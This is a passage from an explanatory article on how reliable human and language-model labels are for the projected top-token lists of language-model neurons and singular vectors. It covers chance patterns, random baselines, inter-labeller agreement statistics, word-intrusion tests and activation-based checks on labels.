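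Misses on that scale are quite possible, particularly in GPT-2, where labellers had to make sense of fragments without any descriptions. Geva and colleagues may be right about the direction of the error, but the difficulty of the task does not establish this. The calculation also depends on an estimate of f from ten lists, and it assumes that labellers treat the leftover words in a real list as they treat the words in a random one. Someone who has already found a strong theme might stretch it to include a few more words, as may have happened with "Then", or might stop looking.

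Their argument works better for semantic concepts than for syntactic ones. Only 4% of the tokens in GPT-2's random lists received a semantic label, so the 24.9% for real vectors would underestimate the true share if labellers missed more than about 12% of the genuine cases. For syntactic concepts, the real and random shares were about the same, so there is no excess over the random lists to support the argument.

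Another labelling task suggests that people do overlook syntax. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers described what passages of text that activated a component had in common. They often named a topic, such as politics, and missed a grammatical pattern, such as plural nouns. If the students did the same with token lists, they missed syntactic patterns in both real and random lists, and may have given some patterns semantic labels instead of syntactic ones. Such mislabelling would not change the share of labelled tokens, so it would not show up in the published percentages or the calculation above.

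## How often unrelated words seem to share a theme

The labellers in the 2022 study found patterns even in lists made from random vectors, which no model had learned. They assigned 16% of the tokens in GPT-2's random lists to a concept. People tend to see connections between unrelated things, and a reader who will accept many different themes is likely to find one that fits by chance. The vocabulary matrix also contributes, because training gives related words similar rows, so they can rank high together even when the vector is random.

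### Apophenia

The psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the term apophenia (*Apophänie* in German) in a 1958 book on the early stages of schizophrenia. He defined it as an "unmotivated seeing of connections" that comes with a feeling of abnormal meaningfulness. He distinguished it from hallucination because the patient perceives real things but reads too much into them. The word now also covers the ordinary habit of finding patterns in random information. Someone labelling a token list can make the same kind of error by seeing an unfounded connection between words that really are on the list.

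The closest psychological research to token labelling concerns how people judge whether words are related. According to one theory of schizophrenia, activation spreads unusually far through a patient's network of word meanings, which brings remote associations to mind. *Loose but Normal* (Mohr, Graves and colleagues, 2001) extended this idea to healthy people. Its two experiments tested whether people who score high on magical ideation, roughly a belief in kinds of causation that most people consider impossible, judge loosely associated words to be more closely related than low scorers do.

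*Individual differences in associative/semantic priming* later tested the theory with reaction times. Participants recognised a word faster when it followed a related word than when it followed an unrelated one. Those who scored higher on some measures of unwarranted belief responded faster overall, but other measures showed no such link, so support for the theory was mixed. If people do differ in how readily they connect words, the rate of false patterns depends on who reads the lists, so the same people should read both the real and the random ones.

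Better-known experiments have used pictures. *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception* (Whitson and Galinsky, 2008) reports six experiments on whether people who feel a lack of control see more patterns in random or unrelated material. Kellogg Insight's *Seeing Is Believing, Unless It Isn’t* describes one of them. Participants first did a symbol-selection task in which some people received random feedback, which weakened their sense of control. They then looked at grainy pictures. Half contained a faint image, such as a chair, a boat or Saturn, and the rest were random dots. All participants found about 95% of the hidden images, but those who had received random feedback also reported images in 43% of the empty pictures. People can therefore be very good at finding real patterns and still report many false ones. By the same reasoning, a labeller's success with real token lists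 doesn't show that they would leave a random list blank.

A lack of control probably doesn't cause people to see illusory patterns. In *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception*, Van Elk and Lodder (2018) ran seven experiments on magical thinking, conspiracy beliefs, paranormal beliefs and the detection of agents, and found no effect in any of them. They also repeated an earlier meta-analysis and found strong evidence of publication bias. *Rationality and perception* reports that participants who lacked control were more cautious about reporting patterns than the baseline group. *Lacking Control* found that people saw more illusory patterns when they lacked control in negative situations, but fewer when they lacked it in positive ones.

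These results are not quite conclusive. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues, 2024) points out that most replication attempts changed either the manipulation or the outcome. It also reports that asking people to recall a time they lacked control changes more than their sense of control, since the memories differ in how emotional they are.

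People report patterns in random material, and for token lists this matters more than why they do. Several people can even report the same pattern. In *Creative, yet not unique?*, participants who rated themselves as more creative saw more patterns in inkblots, including patterns that other participants also saw. People may also see more patterns when told to search for them, as the 2022 labelling instructions told everyone to do. One of the five studies in *Connecting the dots* tested whether searching has this effect by varying whether participants searched for patterns in random coin tosses.

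None of these experiments used token lists, and a rate measured with grainy pictures cannot be applied to lists of words. These experiments are a good reason to run a random baseline, but they do not predict its result.

### Thirty random words

Chance alone can produce themes, even for a reader with no tendency towards apophenia. Suppose a computer draws 30 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, and some category covers 2% of that vocabulary, or about 1,005 tokens. On average, 0.6 of the 30 tokens will belong to the category. The chance that at least four do, which was the minimum for a pattern in the 2022 study, is

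P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − Σ_{k=0}^{3} C(30, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(30−k) ≈ 0.003

If a researcher had named the category before seeing the list, four matches would be good evidence that the list was not random. But labellers choose a theme after reading the words. Suppose a labeller would accept any of 200 such categories, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that at least one fits is then

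1 − (1 − 0.0029)^200 ≈ 0.44

Nearly half of all random lists would contain a pattern. The figure of 200 categories is invented but not unreasonably high. If each category covers 2% of the vocabulary, the average token belongs to four of them, and a word can easily share a topic, a part of speech, a second meaning and a prefix with other words.

Real categories are not independent; "mammals" and "pets", for example, overlap heavily. Depending on the overlap, the chance that a list fits at least one of the 200 categories ranges from 0.3%, if they are all the same category, to 58%, if no list fits more than one.

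The result depends heavily on how many matches the researcher requires and how many categories are open to the labeller:

| Matches required out of 30 | 1 category | 10 categories | 200 categories | 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.29% | 2.9% | 44% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 26% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

With 200 categories, requiring six matches instead of four reduces the chance of a false pattern from 44% to 0.5%. A researcher can also keep the minimum at four and write down ten categories in advance, which reduces the chance to 2.9%, but the vector may promote a category that isn't on the list. Requiring six matches may therefore be better for exploring a model for the first time. A researcher looking for vectors about a specific category, such as units of measurement, can choose that category in advance.

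The minimum number of matches also has to increase with the length of the list. If a labeller reads 50 tokens and still needs only four matches, the chance that unrelated tokens will seem to share a theme rises to 97% with 200 categories.

Broad categories are much easier to fill by accident than narrow ones. A single category that covers 5% of the vocabulary has a 6% chance of at least four matches in 30 tokens, about 21 times the chance for a category that covers 2%. For one that covers 0.1%, or about 50 tokens, the chance is roughly one in 37 million. Four matches in a narrow category are therefore far more convincing than four matches in a broad one such as nouns, as long as the labeller did not invent the narrow category to fit them.

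This calculation does not fully explain the random lists in the 2022 study, where the patterns averaged about ten tokens each. In the calculation, about 90% of the chance patterns have exactly four tokens, and the chance of ten matches in a 2% category is about one in five billion. The larger patterns may be partly due to some labellers using much broader categories, since a category covering a third of the vocabulary would supply ten of 30 random tokens on average. The lists were also not random draws of words.

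### Why random vectors favour related words

Suppose the coordinates of a random vector g are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The score of token w is e_w · g, where e_w is the token's row of the vocabulary matrix. Over many such vectors, this score also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of s times the length of e_w. For two tokens w and u, the correlation between their scores is

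corr(e_w · g, e_u · g) = (e_w · e_u) / (|e_w| |e_u|)

The right-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the two rows, which is close to 1 when the rows point in nearly the same direction. The rows for words that can replace each other in a sentence often do, so these words tend to get high or low scores together, whichever vector a researcher draws.

The effect can be large. If all rows are equally long, a token must score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean to make the top 30 out of 50,257. An unrelated token has about a 0.06% chance of doing so. Suppose the rows for "tea" and "coffee" have a cosine of 0.8, and "coffee" happens to score four standard deviations above the mean on a random vector. The expected score for "tea" is then 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so it has about a 47% chance of making the list, and a reader could see two hot drinks there even though the vector is random.

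A token whose row is 20% longer than the others has almost six times the usual chance of making the top 30. If rare tokens, names or word fragments tend to have long rows in some model, they will fill many of that model's random lists and look like a theme.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that long rows can also put the token a model predicts among a neuron's top 100 by chance. The rate at which this happened ranged from 0.5% in one model to 13% in another, so each model needs its own baseline.

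The choice of baseline changed one of the paper's conclusions. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and found that the tokens its value vectors pick out were no more similar to one another than the tokens that random directions pick out. A comparison with random sets of tokens would have hidden this, because random sets lack the similarity that comes from the vocabulary matrix.

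This seems to conflict with the 2022 study, in which GPT-2's value vectors had more than twice as many labelled tokens as random vectors, but the models and measures were different. Human readers can recognise themes that similarity between rows does not capture. Oskin gives the example of "corner", which is related to streets, rooms and beds although none of those words could replace it.

### Choosing a random baseline

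Each of the usual baselines keeps some features of the real lists and removes others. If real vectors score higher than a baseline, the features it keeps are not enough to explain the higher score.

| Baseline | What it keeps | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random words of matching frequency | How common the words are | Readers find as many themes in any words this common or rare |
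| Gaussian vectors | The trained vocabulary matrix, and the mean and spread of the weights | Any direction gathers related words |
| Shuffled weights | The exact numbers in the real vectors | A few extreme weights produce the themes |
| Random mixtures of real value vectors | The directions that a layer uses most | The themes belong to the layer as a whole, not to single neurons |
| Untrained model | The architecture | Lists are just as readable before training |

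Frequency-matched word lists are the easiest baseline to beat, because they contain no clusters from the vocabulary matrix. They measure readers' tendency to find themes in unrelated words. Oskin used a frequency-matched baseline for a different kind of list, the tokens whose predictions a component contributed to most. Between 84% and 92% of those lists were more coherent than the baseline. But a component with a random vector would also contribute most to tokens with similar rows in that matrix, so random directions would have been a harder baseline to beat.

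Gaussian vectors include those clusters, which makes them a better default. But they point in all directions about equally, while a trained model uses some directions more than others. In Oskin's main model, the running state used only about a quarter of its width. If related words cluster in the directions the model uses, real value vectors could beat Gaussian ones even if no single neuron stood for a concept.

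Researchers can shuffle value vectors in two ways. They can shuffle the 768 numbers within one vector, which keeps any extreme weights but moves them to other coordinates. Or they can shuffle each coordinate's values separately among all the neurons in the layer, which preserves any coordinate that is large in most value vectors but breaks up each neuron's combination of values. The second method usually gives the harder baseline to beat, because a coordinate that is large throughout a layer could push the same tokens up many of the layer's token lists.

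To make a random mixture, a researcher multiplies every value vector in a layer by its own random number and adds up the results. The mixtures tend to point in the same directions as the layer's real vectors, and they keep the relations between coordinates that shuffling destroys. They are the most suitable baseline for testing a claim that a particular neuron stands for a concept. If neurons and mixtures give equally readable lists, the layer may have learned something about the theme, but the neuron is no better a unit for describing it than an arbitrary mixture.

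Random mixtures of value vectors would also be a useful test of Millidge and Black's preference for singular vectors. The singular vectors of a layer's output matrix that a researcher can project onto the vocabulary are mixtures of that layer's value vectors, so comparing them with random mixtures would show whether singular value decomposition finds especially readable ones.

An untrained model adds little. Before training, the vocabulary matrix is random too, so related words have unrelated rows and the top-token lists amount to random draws of tokens. If the researcher randomises only the layers and keeps the trained vocabulary matrix, the value vectors become Gaussian vectors, which are already in the table.

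Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of randomised model in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They found that, in many settings, automated scores for the features of sparse autoencoders (networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts) were similar for randomised and trained models.

### Two different reports about random vectors

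As a baseline, Millidge and Black also applied their method to random Gaussian matrices. They reported no semantic structure, whereas the 2022 labellers found patterns in random lists. The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix also point in random directions, so the vectors do not explain the difference.

The two studies used very different standards, though. When Millidge and Black labelled trained matrices by hand, they called a list interpretable only if about 70–80% of its tokens fitted a semantic theme. The 2022 study required only four tokens out of 30, or 13%, to fit a pattern, and it also counted syntactic patterns. If Millidge and Black held their random lists to their usual standard, both reports can be right, because random vectors could often produce a small or loose pattern but almost never a list in which most words belong together.

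Millidge and Black do not say how many random lists they read or how many came close, so we still don't know exactly how rare such lists are. If a reader checks ten random lists and finds no clean ones, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 random lists with no clean ones, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. An author who has searched every value vector in the smallest GPT-2 needs to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. Nobody is likely to read 30,000 random lists by hand, so a program or a language model would have to score them, using the same rule as for the real lists.

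### Failed training runs with higher scores

A baseline helps only if a higher score means that a model has more structure worth describing. Oskin found a case where a higher score did not mean this. Oskin trained eight models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. Five converged, and three ended up clearly worse at predicting text. Such failures can be common at this scale. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), only five of nine runs with identical settings produced a usable model.

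Oskin's measure, called ov@K, shows how well a neuron's weights identify the tokens that activate it. It starts with a set of frequent tokens, 512 in the main experiments. For each token t, Oskin inserts t at a fixed position in several texts and averages the resulting inputs to the neuron's layer. The average, a_t, represents how that layer receives the token. If k is the neuron's key, the predicted list P contains the K tokens with the highest values of

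s(t) = (k − k̄) · (a_t − ā)

where k̄ and ā are means that Oskin subtracts to centre the two vectors. The actual list A comes from running the model on different texts and finding the K tokens that activate the neuron most. For the comparison of training runs, Oskin ranked the tokens within each text and averaged the ranks. The score is the share of tokens that the two lists have in common, averaged over neurons:

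ov@K = |P ∩ A| / K

With K = 8, a neuron scores 37.5% if three of its eight predicted tokens are correct. Random guessing among 512 tokens would average 1.6%.

Every failed model scored higher (40.7% to 49.2%) than every converged model (33.6% to 38.4%), although the failed models were worse language models.

Oskin attributes this to a loss of variety in what the early layers receive. The evidence is a measure called the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions the vectors a_t vary along. If λ_i is the variance along direction i, the ratio is

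PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

The measure equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 768 if the variation is equal along all 768 directions. Averaged over the first five layers, it was between 98 and 107 in the converged models and between 30 and 46 in the failed ones. At a single layer, it fell to about 2 in one failed model and about 1 in another.

An extreme case shows why this raises the score. If a layer's inputs vary along only one direction, any key can do little more than sort the tokens along that direction, forwards or backwards. The predicted list will then nearly always match the actual one, but every neuron in the layer will have one of the same two lists.

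The measure concerns the inputs to neurons, so it does not show that failed models also have more readable top-token lists. But the same thing could happen with those lists if most of a layer's value vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, because one readable list would then appear thousands of times and raise the layer's average score. Oskin saw something similar with another measure, which compared how strongly neurons responded to their best single name with a random baseline. One nearly collapsed model scored 16.9 times the baseline, even though its 1,536 neurons shared only nine different names.

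## Whether two labellers give the same label

A random baseline does not show whether two labellers would find the same theme in a real list. If one labeller calls a value vector "food and drink" and another sees only unrelated words, the label depends on who read the list, even if labellers find themes far more often in real lists than in random ones.

Labellers can disagree about whether a list has a theme, which tokens belong to it, and what to call it. Two people who both see a theme in "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" may differ over whether "bar" belongs. If they accept all seven words, one may still call the theme "food and drink" and the other "eating out". Agreement that a theme exists is the easiest to measure, because each labeller answers yes or no. But it is weak evidence for any particular label, since two people who see different themes would both answer yes.

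In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) separated some of these questions in a study of image networks. Five people looked at bird photographs in which the regions that had most influenced the network were highlighted. They sorted the regions into groups and named the groups, and could leave out regions that made no sense to them. The researchers examined how far the five had chosen the same regions to group and, separately, how far their groups matched. They found significant agreement about what the regions showed. They wrote that if agreement were poor, explanations might have to differ between annotators.

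### Kappa

Raw agreement is the share of lists on which two labellers give the same answer. It can be high for a dull reason, since two people who say yes to most lists will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect if each labeller kept their own rate of yes answers but gave them to lists at random. Suppose two labellers read the same 100 lists:

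| | B: meaningful | B: meaningless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: meaningful | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| A: meaningless | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 76 of the 100 lists, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.76. By chance, both would say "meaningful" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and "meaningless" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the expected agreement p_e is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, well below the observed agreement.

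When one labeller calls a list meaningful, the other agrees 85% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the first calls it meaningless. This kappa is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 100 lists. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.5, and halving its width would take 400 lists.

Kappa depends on how lopsided the answers are. If each labeller had called 50 lists meaningful and they had still agreed on 76, kappa would have been 0.52. If both had called every list meaningful, p_e would be 1 and kappa would be undefined (0/0). Labellers can come close to this in practice. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, had graduate students and GPT-5-mini label patterns in regions of a model's activation space. Both could answer "no pattern" but rarely did, and the study left that answer out of its results.

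Mixing random lists in with the real ones gives labellers some lists they should reject. Kappa still needs to be calculated separately for the real lists, because random lists that are easy to spot would raise the overall kappa without making the labels for the real lists more reliable.

### Comparing groups and names

A simple measure of how far two labellers agree on which tokens belong to a theme is the number of tokens both chose divided by the number either chose. In the completed WikiLM list from the 2022 study, the labeller put 24 words under "positions/directions". A reader who took the theme to be an animal's body might choose "anterior", "posterior", "upperparts", "fore", "hind", "rear" and "chin". Five of those seven are among the 24, so the overlap is 5/26, or 19%.

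When a labeller finds several groups, the overlap in labelled tokens can miss disagreement about how to group them. Suppose a second labeller splits the first's group of 24 words into 16 about space and 8 about time, and keeps the "naming" group of three. Both have labelled the same 27 words, so the overlap is 100%. But the first labeller put 279 pairs of words together, and the second kept only 151 of those pairs (54%) together. The adjusted Rand index, which counts pairs and corrects for chance much as kappa does, is 0.33.

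Names are harder to compare, because "hot drinks" and "tea and coffee" share no words but mean nearly the same thing. One option is to give a third person ten lists and one labeller's names for them, and ask the person to match each name to its list. Guessing would get one right on average. The third person can accept different wordings, but may also match a vague name correctly if the lists are very different. Some of the lists should therefore have similar themes.

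### The nearest published figures

No published study appears to give an agreement coefficient for labels of value vectors, singular vectors or any other weights projected to the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues gave none for their 2022 annotations. Without a measurement, agreement on these labels could be high or low.

The closest evidence comes from a study of the language model BERT. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) sorted the vectors that BERT computed for about 210,000 words of news text into 1,000 clusters. Three annotators examined 279 of these. They judged whether each cluster was meaningful and, where the method had identified a neighbouring cluster, whether the two would form a meaningful group. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), was 0.61 on the first question and 0.64 on the second.

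These figures probably overstate how well the annotators agreed with one another. Dalvi and colleagues compared each annotator's answers with consolidated answers, which were produced by resolving disagreements among the same three annotators. If everyone answered yes or no and the consolidated answer always followed the majority, then whenever one annotator dissented, one of the three disagreed with the consolidated answer, but two of the three possible pairs disagreed with each other. Disagreement between annotators would then be twice the published rate, about 17% instead of 8% for the first question and 36% instead of 18% for the second. With the same allowance for chance, kappa would fall to about 0.2 and 0.3. This is the worst case, because the gap would be smaller if the consolidated answer sometimes matched the dissenter's.

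Unlike readers of a top-token list, the annotators also saw the sentences in which the words occurred and could reuse labels from earlier rounds, which makes it easier to choose the same label.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* reports that two students disagreed on 14% of the 500 components they sorted, with a kappa of 0.81. The students only had to choose among five fixed types (semantic, syntactic, lexical, prediction and other), and they saw tokens in context. Agreement was lowest for "other", the type for components with no consistent pattern, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the rest. Choosing "other" is the closest match to deciding that a token list has no theme.

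Agreement can also be good when people are given a definition first. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), annotators used a written definition to judge whether texts expressed ambition or envy, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for each concept. A labeller reading a token list has to come up with the concept as well as apply it.

| Study | Judgement | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Is this word cluster meaningful? | 92% | 0.61 |
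| Dalvi and colleagues | Do these two clusters belong together? | 82% | 0.64 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* | Which of five types is this component? | 86% | 0.81 |
| *What are They Thinking?* | Does this text express ambition, or envy? | – | 0.75 |

The highest raw agreement goes with the lowest kappa because kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators found 87% of the clusters meaningful, so they would often have agreed by chance. The 500 components came in equal numbers from five types, so chance would have produced agreement only about a fifth of the time.

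### 960 lists in six hours

Millidge and Black took the input matrix of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 feed-forward layers and projected its first 40 singular vectors onto the vocabulary. They then marked each of the 960 resulting token lists by hand as interpretable or not. This took about six hours of focused work, or a little over 20 seconds per list.

They described their threshold, roughly 70–80% of tokens on a theme, as subjective. They rejected lists that clearly mixed several themes, and leaned towards rejecting the many early-layer lists whose theme was vague or very broad. On a list of 15 tokens, the length they later gave GPT-3, a 70% threshold requires 11 matching tokens and 80% requires 12, so one ambiguous token can decide whether a list passes.

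They did not report a second set of hand labels for the same lists, so we can't calculate how often two people would have agreed. They wrote that their own labels were often "debatable and noisy" and that they sometimes preferred GPT-3's judgement. Their strictness makes the labels more credible as a lower estimate of how many lists have a theme, but it doesn't show that another strict reader would pass the same lists.

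### GPT-3 as the second labeller

Millidge and Black estimated that labelling 50 singular vectors by hand for every attention head would take about 100 hours for GPT-2 medium and 330 hours for GPT-2 XL. They therefore used GPT-3 to label the first 30 singular vectors of the feed-forward matrices in three sizes of GPT-2.

The prompt presented the task to GPT-3 as a verbal aptitude test, with several solved examples before the new list. The results depended heavily on those examples. GPT-3 made up themes for unreadable lists if too many examples had themes, and rejected every list if too many had none. If one example was about fire, it might label other lists as being about fire. Adding a single example sometimes made the labels much worse. Sampling several answers did not help, because GPT-3 kept giving the same answer even when it was clearly wrong, so its agreement with itself did not show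 that its labels were reliable.

To catch made-up themes, Millidge and Black added a verifier, a second prompt in which GPT-3 judged whether the proposed label was correct for the list. They counted a vector as interpretable only if the first prompt produced a theme and the verifier accepted it. The verifier caught some made-up themes but also rejected some sensible labels, and Millidge and Black thought a bias towards finding themes remained. The verifier was not an independent labeller, since GPT-3 had also proposed the labels.

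The solved examples in the prompt were debatable. One list of 15 tokens includes "total", "sole", "complete", "all" and "unconditional", and the answer given as correct is "no shared semantic meaning". Another reader could easily label it "completeness". The fragments "otal", "olute" and "ogether" also fit that label, as endings of "total", "absolute" and "altogether", which brings the count to eight. Eight is too few for the hand-labelling threshold, but it is a majority, and the question in the prompt is what "most of these words" have in common.

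A list in the verifier prompt is even more borderline. It includes "feather", "flying", "Wings", several balloon tokens and "FAA" (the US aviation regulator). The prompt again treats "no shared semantic meaning" as correct. Ten of the 15 tokens concern flight or wind, and counting "egg" as a bird word would make 11, enough for a 70% threshold.

Another example is wrong in the opposite direction, giving "prepositions" as the answer for a list of very common words and punctuation marks, although only five of the 15 tokens can be prepositions. The verifier prompt also accepts "verbs" for a list with "lost", "vanished", "forgotten" and "disappeared", which many people would label "loss". Both labels fit, but only "loss" is the kind of semantic theme that Millidge and Black counted by hand.

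The hand labels and GPT-3's labels differed in how readability changed from the strongest singular vectors to the weaker ones. In the hand labels, the first vector was usually unreadable, the middle ones were the clearest, and readability then declined. GPT-3's labels showed no such trend, and it counted about 70–80% of vectors as interpretable throughout the first 30. Millidge and Black called this "a major inconsistency".

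The "prepositions" example in the prompt may explain part of the difference. Hand labelling usually found no theme in the strongest singular vector, whose words are very common, but the example taught GPT-3 to label such lists. GPT-3's labels could lack the decline because it made up themes for the weaker vectors, or partly because its labels stop at the thirtieth vector while the hand labels continue to the fortieth.

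Hand labelling and GPT-3 both found more readable vectors in later layers, and Millidge and Black considered the automated results largely consistent with their own impressions. But similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because two labellers who each accept 75% of the lists may agree on as few as half of them. The hand labels and GPT-3's labels should overlap on 720 vectors, the first 30 from each of the 24 input matrices. That is plenty to calculate kappa, which Millidge and Black did not report.

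### Labels that change on a second reading

More recent work treats labels as provisional. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the distribution of the data is as far as possible from a bell curve. They applied it to the activations of three small language models, so their labellers read passages of text instead of projected weights. But Liu and Han had someone check the labels, which few studies of token lists have done.

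Expert annotators labelled 150 randomly chosen components, revising each label as they tested it, and had high confidence in 127 of the labels. A second expert then reviewed those 127, wrote new test sentences for each, scored the label from 0 to 10 and suggested better wording where possible. The second expert judged 121 labels supported and the other six partly supported.

This is encouraging, but it measures whether someone accepts a label after seeing it, which is easier than arriving at the same label alone. The check also left out the 23 components without a high-confidence label. The supported labels cover 81% of all 150 components.

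Many of the revisions were small, such as "Gaming language" becoming "video-game discourse". Others changed the claim. "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period", so a component that seemed to be about a topic turned out to mark a full stop in a reference list. "Water, Removed" became "water token", which dropped "Removed". These two original labels scored 9 and 8 out of 10, so a high score does not mean that the two experts would have named the same concept. Liu and Han could have measured whether they would if the second expert had written a label before seeing the first one.

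Labellers also need to know which end or direction they are naming. Liu and Han labelled only the end of each component with the strongest example, because the two ends can have different meanings. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which decomposes attention heads in the image-and-text model CLIP, describes each pair of singular vectors as an input direction that the head reads from and an output direction that it writes to. Two people who label opposite ends of a component, or different directions in a pair, may give different names without disagreeing.

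Using a language model can make labels repeatable. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a Mistral model to name clusters from up to 20 tokens, four passages and ten next-token predictions. The model always picks its most probable next token, so the same input should give the same label. Another model might still produce a different label. The paper treats its labels as hypotheses and keeps them out of the measures it uses to discover concepts, although two of its summaries by category depend on them.

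### Finding the word that does not belong

A word intrusion test checks whether words share a theme without anyone having to name it. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang et al., 2009) introduced the test for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a document collection into topics. The researcher mixes a topic's top words with one word that does not belong and asks people to find the intruder. If the top words have a clear theme, most people will succeed.

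Researchers later used the test on word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a model. *Word Equations* (2020) gives the example "beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants", where "devote" is the intruder. *SPINE* (2017) chose each intruder from words in the bottom half of the tested dimension's ranking and the top tenth of another's, so that it was a plausible top word for a different dimension.

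Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave three annotators tests for both ends of 512 dimensions, or 1,024 tests per method. Each test had four top words and an intruder. They compared the original dimensions of the embeddings with independent components:

| Source of the words | Intruder found | All three right | All three chose the same wrong word |
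|---|---|---|---|
| Original dimensions | 31% | 9% | 12% |
| Independent components | 42% | 19% | 8% |
| Guessing | 20% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

The guessing rates in the last two columns are for annotators who each pick one of the five words at random. The independent components did better, and their 42% is a stronger result than it seems, because Musil and Mareček expected only one end of each component to have a theme.

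The last column shows that annotators can agree and still be wrong. For the original dimensions, they unanimously chose a wrong word more often than they unanimously found the intruder. In those cases, they probably saw a theme that linked the intruder to three of the real top words. If they had labelled the lists, they might well have agreed on that theme and achieved a high kappa, even though the intruder was not one of the dimension's top words.

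Word intrusion can also test a label. *Word Equations* ran the task with and without the dimension's label as a hint. If people find the intruder more often with the label, the label is informative about the other words.

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) criticises the test as expensive and points out that it gives only a yes-or-no verdict for each dimension. Language models can reduce the cost. Musil and Mareček also ran a version with GPT-3.5. For independent components, GPT-3.5 found 46% of the intruders and GPT-4 found 51%. GPT-3.5 tended to pick words in certain positions, so they repeated each test with the intruder in each of the five positions and required at least three correct answers.

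Another approach replaces the reader with a formula. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) compares the average distance among the top five words with their average distance from an intruder. Topic-model researchers have long used related automated coherence scores, which measure how often top words occur together in text. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Alexander Hoyle and colleagues found that such scores could rank one model above another when human judgements did not. Distance scores for vocabulary projections would also partly measure the vocabulary matrix instead of the neuron, because even random vectors have top tokens with similar rows in that matrix.

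The intruder in a token list should match the other tokens in form, because human readers could easily spot a whole word among fragments, or a capitalised word among lower-case ones, by its appearance alone. Near-duplicates should also be removed from the list. Four forms of "thank" would make any intruder obvious, but would show only that the vector promotes one word. The same people should also take the test on random lists, to show how much easier the real ones are.

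## Testing a label against what the component does

Agreement between labellers shows only that several people see the same idea in a list. Testing whether that idea describes the component requires running the model to see what the component responds to and what it changes.

### How a label becomes a story

A post-hoc narrative is an explanation someone devises after seeing a result and could have adjusted to fit a different one. With token lists, such a narrative often forms when the labeller broadens a label until it covers the stray tokens, then infers from the label what the component does in the model.

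For one GPT-2 value vector, Geva and colleagues list the tokens "refere, Messages, promises, Relations, accept, acceptance, Accept, assertions, persistence, warn". A reader who notices "Relations" might think of international relations and label the vector "diplomacy", since governments exchange messages, make promises, accept terms and warn each other, and "refere" could be the start of "referendum". The reader might then claim that the neuron helps GPT-2 describe negotiations. Another reader could start from "promises" and choose the label "commitment in a relationship". Replacing "warn" with "hug" would remove a word that fits the first label and add one that fits the second, but both readers could still keep their labels.

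Language models produce such stories too, partly because researchers ask for them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to state the vector's "meaning or function" in one specific sentence and to "disregard any noise in the list", but did not offer it the option of finding no theme. For one component of Gemma-2 2B, it named days, weeks, weekends and months, and added that the component "likely pertains to scheduling or planning events". The time words describe the tokens, but scheduling is a guess about what the component is for. A label based on the text that most strongly activated the same component was "References to political events and milestones".

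The remedy is to write down, before looking at the results, what should happen if the label is right and which results would count against it. If the value vector above stands for diplomacy, its neuron should fire more strongly on passages about treaties than on passages about football. Raising the vector's coefficient should make "embassy" and "ambassador" more likely, and both words should rank high in the projection even though they are not among the ten printed tokens. The label "commitment in a relationship" leads to different predictions, so the same experiment could help a researcher choose between the two labels.

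### An input test and an output test

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned this idea into two automatic tests and applied them mainly to features of sparse autoencoders. These features are learned directions in a model's activations, and a researcher can project them onto the vocabulary just like value vectors. The team sampled features at random from every layer of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and also tested ordinary neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct.

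The input test checks whether text that matches the label activates the component. Given the label, Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that should activate the component and five unrelated ones. The researchers run all ten through the model and record the component's highest activation in each sentence. The label passes if the average is higher for the matching sentences than for the unrelated ones.

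How easily an arbitrary label passes this test depends on the component. For a neuron that is nearly always at least slightly active, an arbitrary label should pass about half the time, because neither group of sentences is related to what the neuron responds to. Most autoencoder features are at zero on most text, so with an arbitrary label the average activation will often be zero for both groups, and the label fails. A pass rate of 60% would therefore be poor for neurons but much more impressive for autoencoder features.

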